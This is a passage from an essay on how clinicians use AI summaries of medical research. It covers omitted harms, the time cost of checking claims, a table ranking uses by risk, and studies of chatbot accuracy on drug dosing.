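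*Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes a study by Etkin and colleagues in which strong readers understood a text less accurately from an AI summary than from the original, possibly because the summary left out important details. The same may be true of most doctors, who are presumably strong readers.

### The paper that nobody opens

A doctor can correct a wrong first impression only if she opens the paper. A trial might find two heartburn drugs equally effective but kidney injuries twice as common with one of them, and the summary might read "no significant difference between the two drugs". A family doctor who prescribes the riskier drug every day would see nothing new in that summary and wouldn't open the paper.

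Summaries tend to leave out harms and limits, so a paper that matters only because it reports a side effect is especially likely to look dull. This is a problem in the example of the 60 papers, where missing one paper in six would be tolerable if the misses were random, because colleagues and later reviews would fill the gaps. In the shopping experiment, negative summaries also influenced people more than positive ones. If the same is true for research, a wrong dismissal is more likely to stick than wrong enthusiasm.

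Nobody seems to have measured how often clinicians wrongly dismiss a paper because of an AI summary. The only evidence is indirect, such as the earlier finding, which Wang and colleagues cite, that people who see AI summaries are less likely to click on the links. A reader can roughly estimate her own rate by opening a few of the papers she rejects each month.

### From choosing papers to treating patients

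Even a careful clinician can begin by using a summary to decide what to read and end up relying on it in patient care. Suppose she skims a digest on Sunday and reads that a new drug prevents strokes. She means to open the trial but doesn't. When a patient asks about strokes on Thursday, she remembers the result but forgets that she never checked it.

The *Trial Files* survey suggests that digests encourage readers to make treatment decisions without reading the full paper. Of the 43 respondents, 42 agreed that the summaries were comprehensive and included the key information they looked for, and 40 agreed that the issues on older trials helped them understand the evidence behind current practice. People who think a summary is complete have little reason to read the paper, and those without a journal subscription often can't. This evidence is indirect because the survey didn't ask about treatment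 decisions.

Publishers of digests should therefore assume that some readers will act on the text. Adding the absolute effect, the main harms and the people studied would take about two more sentences per trial. A warning to read the full paper is easier to add but probably helps less.

### If checking means reading the studies, what has been saved?

Ashoo puts the dilemma bluntly. If a physician has to read the studies, interpret them and weigh the competing evidence to find out whether an answer is right, "Why use an AI at all?" The saving can be written as

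minutes saved = *T* − (*r* + *k* × *c*)

where *T* is the time she would need to answer the question without the tool, *r* is the time to read the summary, *k* is the number of decisive claims and *c* is the time to check each one. With two minutes for reading and three claims at six minutes each, the summary costs her 20 minutes. If finding and reading the trials herself would take 45 minutes, she saves 25. If a good Cochrane review already answers the question and she can find and read its conclusions in ten minutes, she loses ten.

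One reply to Ashoo is that confirming a passage is quicker than finding it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people judge whether an AI had correctly extracted facts from articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the AI's answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had an LLM's explanation of the answer. The group with the three paragraphs was faster than the group with the full article and about as accurate. The group with the explanation was also fast but missed more of the errors. The LLM had been told to justify the answer, which is roughly what a chatbot does when a doctor asks why its answer is right.

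Checking a summary against passages from the paper works for a claim such as "patients took 20 mg a day", which is either in the paper or not. It does not work for omissions, because no passage shows that a summary has left out a trial. It also works less well for complicated claims, for which Irons and colleagues think the full source may be safer. Their study used short news articles for the general public. With long medical papers, the advantage of passages could be larger, but so could the risk of missing something in the rest of the text.

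Checking only the decisive claims, as in the example, where *k* is 3 and not 20, requires the doctor to recognize them. She knows that the kidney results matter in her own field, but in another field she may use her 18 minutes to check the wrong three claims. She also can't mark a claim for checking if the summary omits it.

Sharing the work is a better answer where it is possible. At six minutes a claim and three claims a summary, checking the three summaries in an issue of *Trial Files* against the full papers would take one clinician 54 minutes. Divided among 648 subscribers, that is five seconds each. A hospital could do the same for the questions its doctors ask most often. But nobody can check in advance whether a trial applies to a particular patient, so each doctor still has to do that herself.

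Ashoo himself accepts that AI may help physicians find information or think of a diagnosis they would have overlooked. In such cases they get a better answer, which can be worth having even if they save no time.

### Uses in order of risk

Marshall (2026), in *What doctors need to know about AI's rising role in medical research*, writes that there is no consensus on when researchers should not use AI. Clinicians who read research don't seem to have one either. As one way to set limits, the table ranks seven uses by the harm an error could plausibly do to a patient.

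| Use | Likely harm | Who can notice an error | Least check required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing papers | Wasted time, or an important paper left unread | The reader, but only for papers she opens | Open a few rejected papers now and then |
| Orientation in a new topic | A wrong general picture that colors later reading | The reader as she learns more, or a colleague in the field | Read one recent guideline or systematic review |
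| Preparing a journal club | A whole group learns a wrong result | Anyone there who has read the paper | The presenter reads the full paper |
| A draft that an expert edits | The error reaches everyone who trusts the expert | The editor, if she has the sources open | Compare numbers and conclusions with the full papers, and look up harms separately |
| A patient leaflet | Patients overrate a benefit or miss a warning | The clinician who reviews it, rarely the patients | The same check as for a draft, plus questions to a few patients about the content |
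| A dose | Poisoning or an ineffective treatment, possibly within days | The prescriber or a pharmacist | Look up the official prescribing information every time |
| A treatment choice | A harmful treatment, or a good one withheld, possibly for years | A clinician who knows both the patient and the evidence | Check every decisive claim, search for missing evidence and consider the patient |

Only the first two uses are strictly reading aids, and in both the reader can go ahead before anyone has checked the summary. But choosing papers belongs much lower in the table if the reader is working on a guideline or a systematic review, because leaving out a study can then affect every patient the document covers.

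Checking a summary adds almost no work for a journal club, since the point of the meeting is to examine the paper. A presenter who works from the summary instead has not done that examination.

Having an expert edit a draft offers less protection than one might expect. In the simulation with AI-drafted messages to patients, 80% of the physicians agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload, according to Medical Economics, yet most of them missed each serious error. Their workload may have fallen partly because they skipped some of the checking. For leaflets, *Large Language Models for Generating Patient Education Materials* reviewed 30 studies, all of which concluded that professional review was necessary. Most found the texts harder to read than the recommended sixth-grade level.

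Treatment choice comes last because errors there are much harder to find, even though a wrong dose can kill faster. For example, no official document covers whether a frail 84-year-old woman should switch drugs.

### What practitioners do

Adam Rodman uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose, but told Spichak that he takes tricky cases to a general-purpose model for a second opinion. This seems at first to be the opposite of what the table recommends, but it makes sense if simplicity is the test, since a dose is a short fact that is easy to compare with another source. He didn't mention whether he makes that comparison.

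The evidence on doses is encouraging but limited. Pharmacy Times' *AI and Drug Information* (2026) describes a study by Surbaugh and Moeller that tested AI tools on dosing questions about long-acting antipsychotic injections. OpenEvidence was 95% accurate and ChatGPT 40%, and most of the errors concerned what to do after a missed dose. OpenEvidence got one question wrong, which implies a test of only about 20 questions, so its true error rate on such questions could be as high as 22%. In another study, by Ipema and colleagues, OpenEvidence scored 17.8 out of 25 on 30 drug questions, the best of five chatbots, but pharmacists' answers scored significantly higher than all five. OpenEvidence's answer to the Wisconsin pharmacists contained a dangerously high dose, so a minute spent checking the prescribing information seems worthwhile.

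Joel Selanikio, a pediatrician at Georgetown University Hospital, told Spichak that he gets better answers from OpenEvidence than from general models, partly because it gives references and has a layout designed for clinicians. But he thinks following every recommendation for every patient "would be crazy" and a huge waste of resources. A recommendation can match the research and still lead to a test or treatment that a particular child doesn't need, and Selanikio can tell because the questions are in his own field.

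Jessica Bergsbaken, who led the Wisconsin study, is the most cautious of the three. Her advice to use AI tools alongside other resources is sound for the lower half of the table, as long as the other resource is independent, as the prescribing information is. A second chatbot that draws on the same abstracts may only repeat the first one's mistake.
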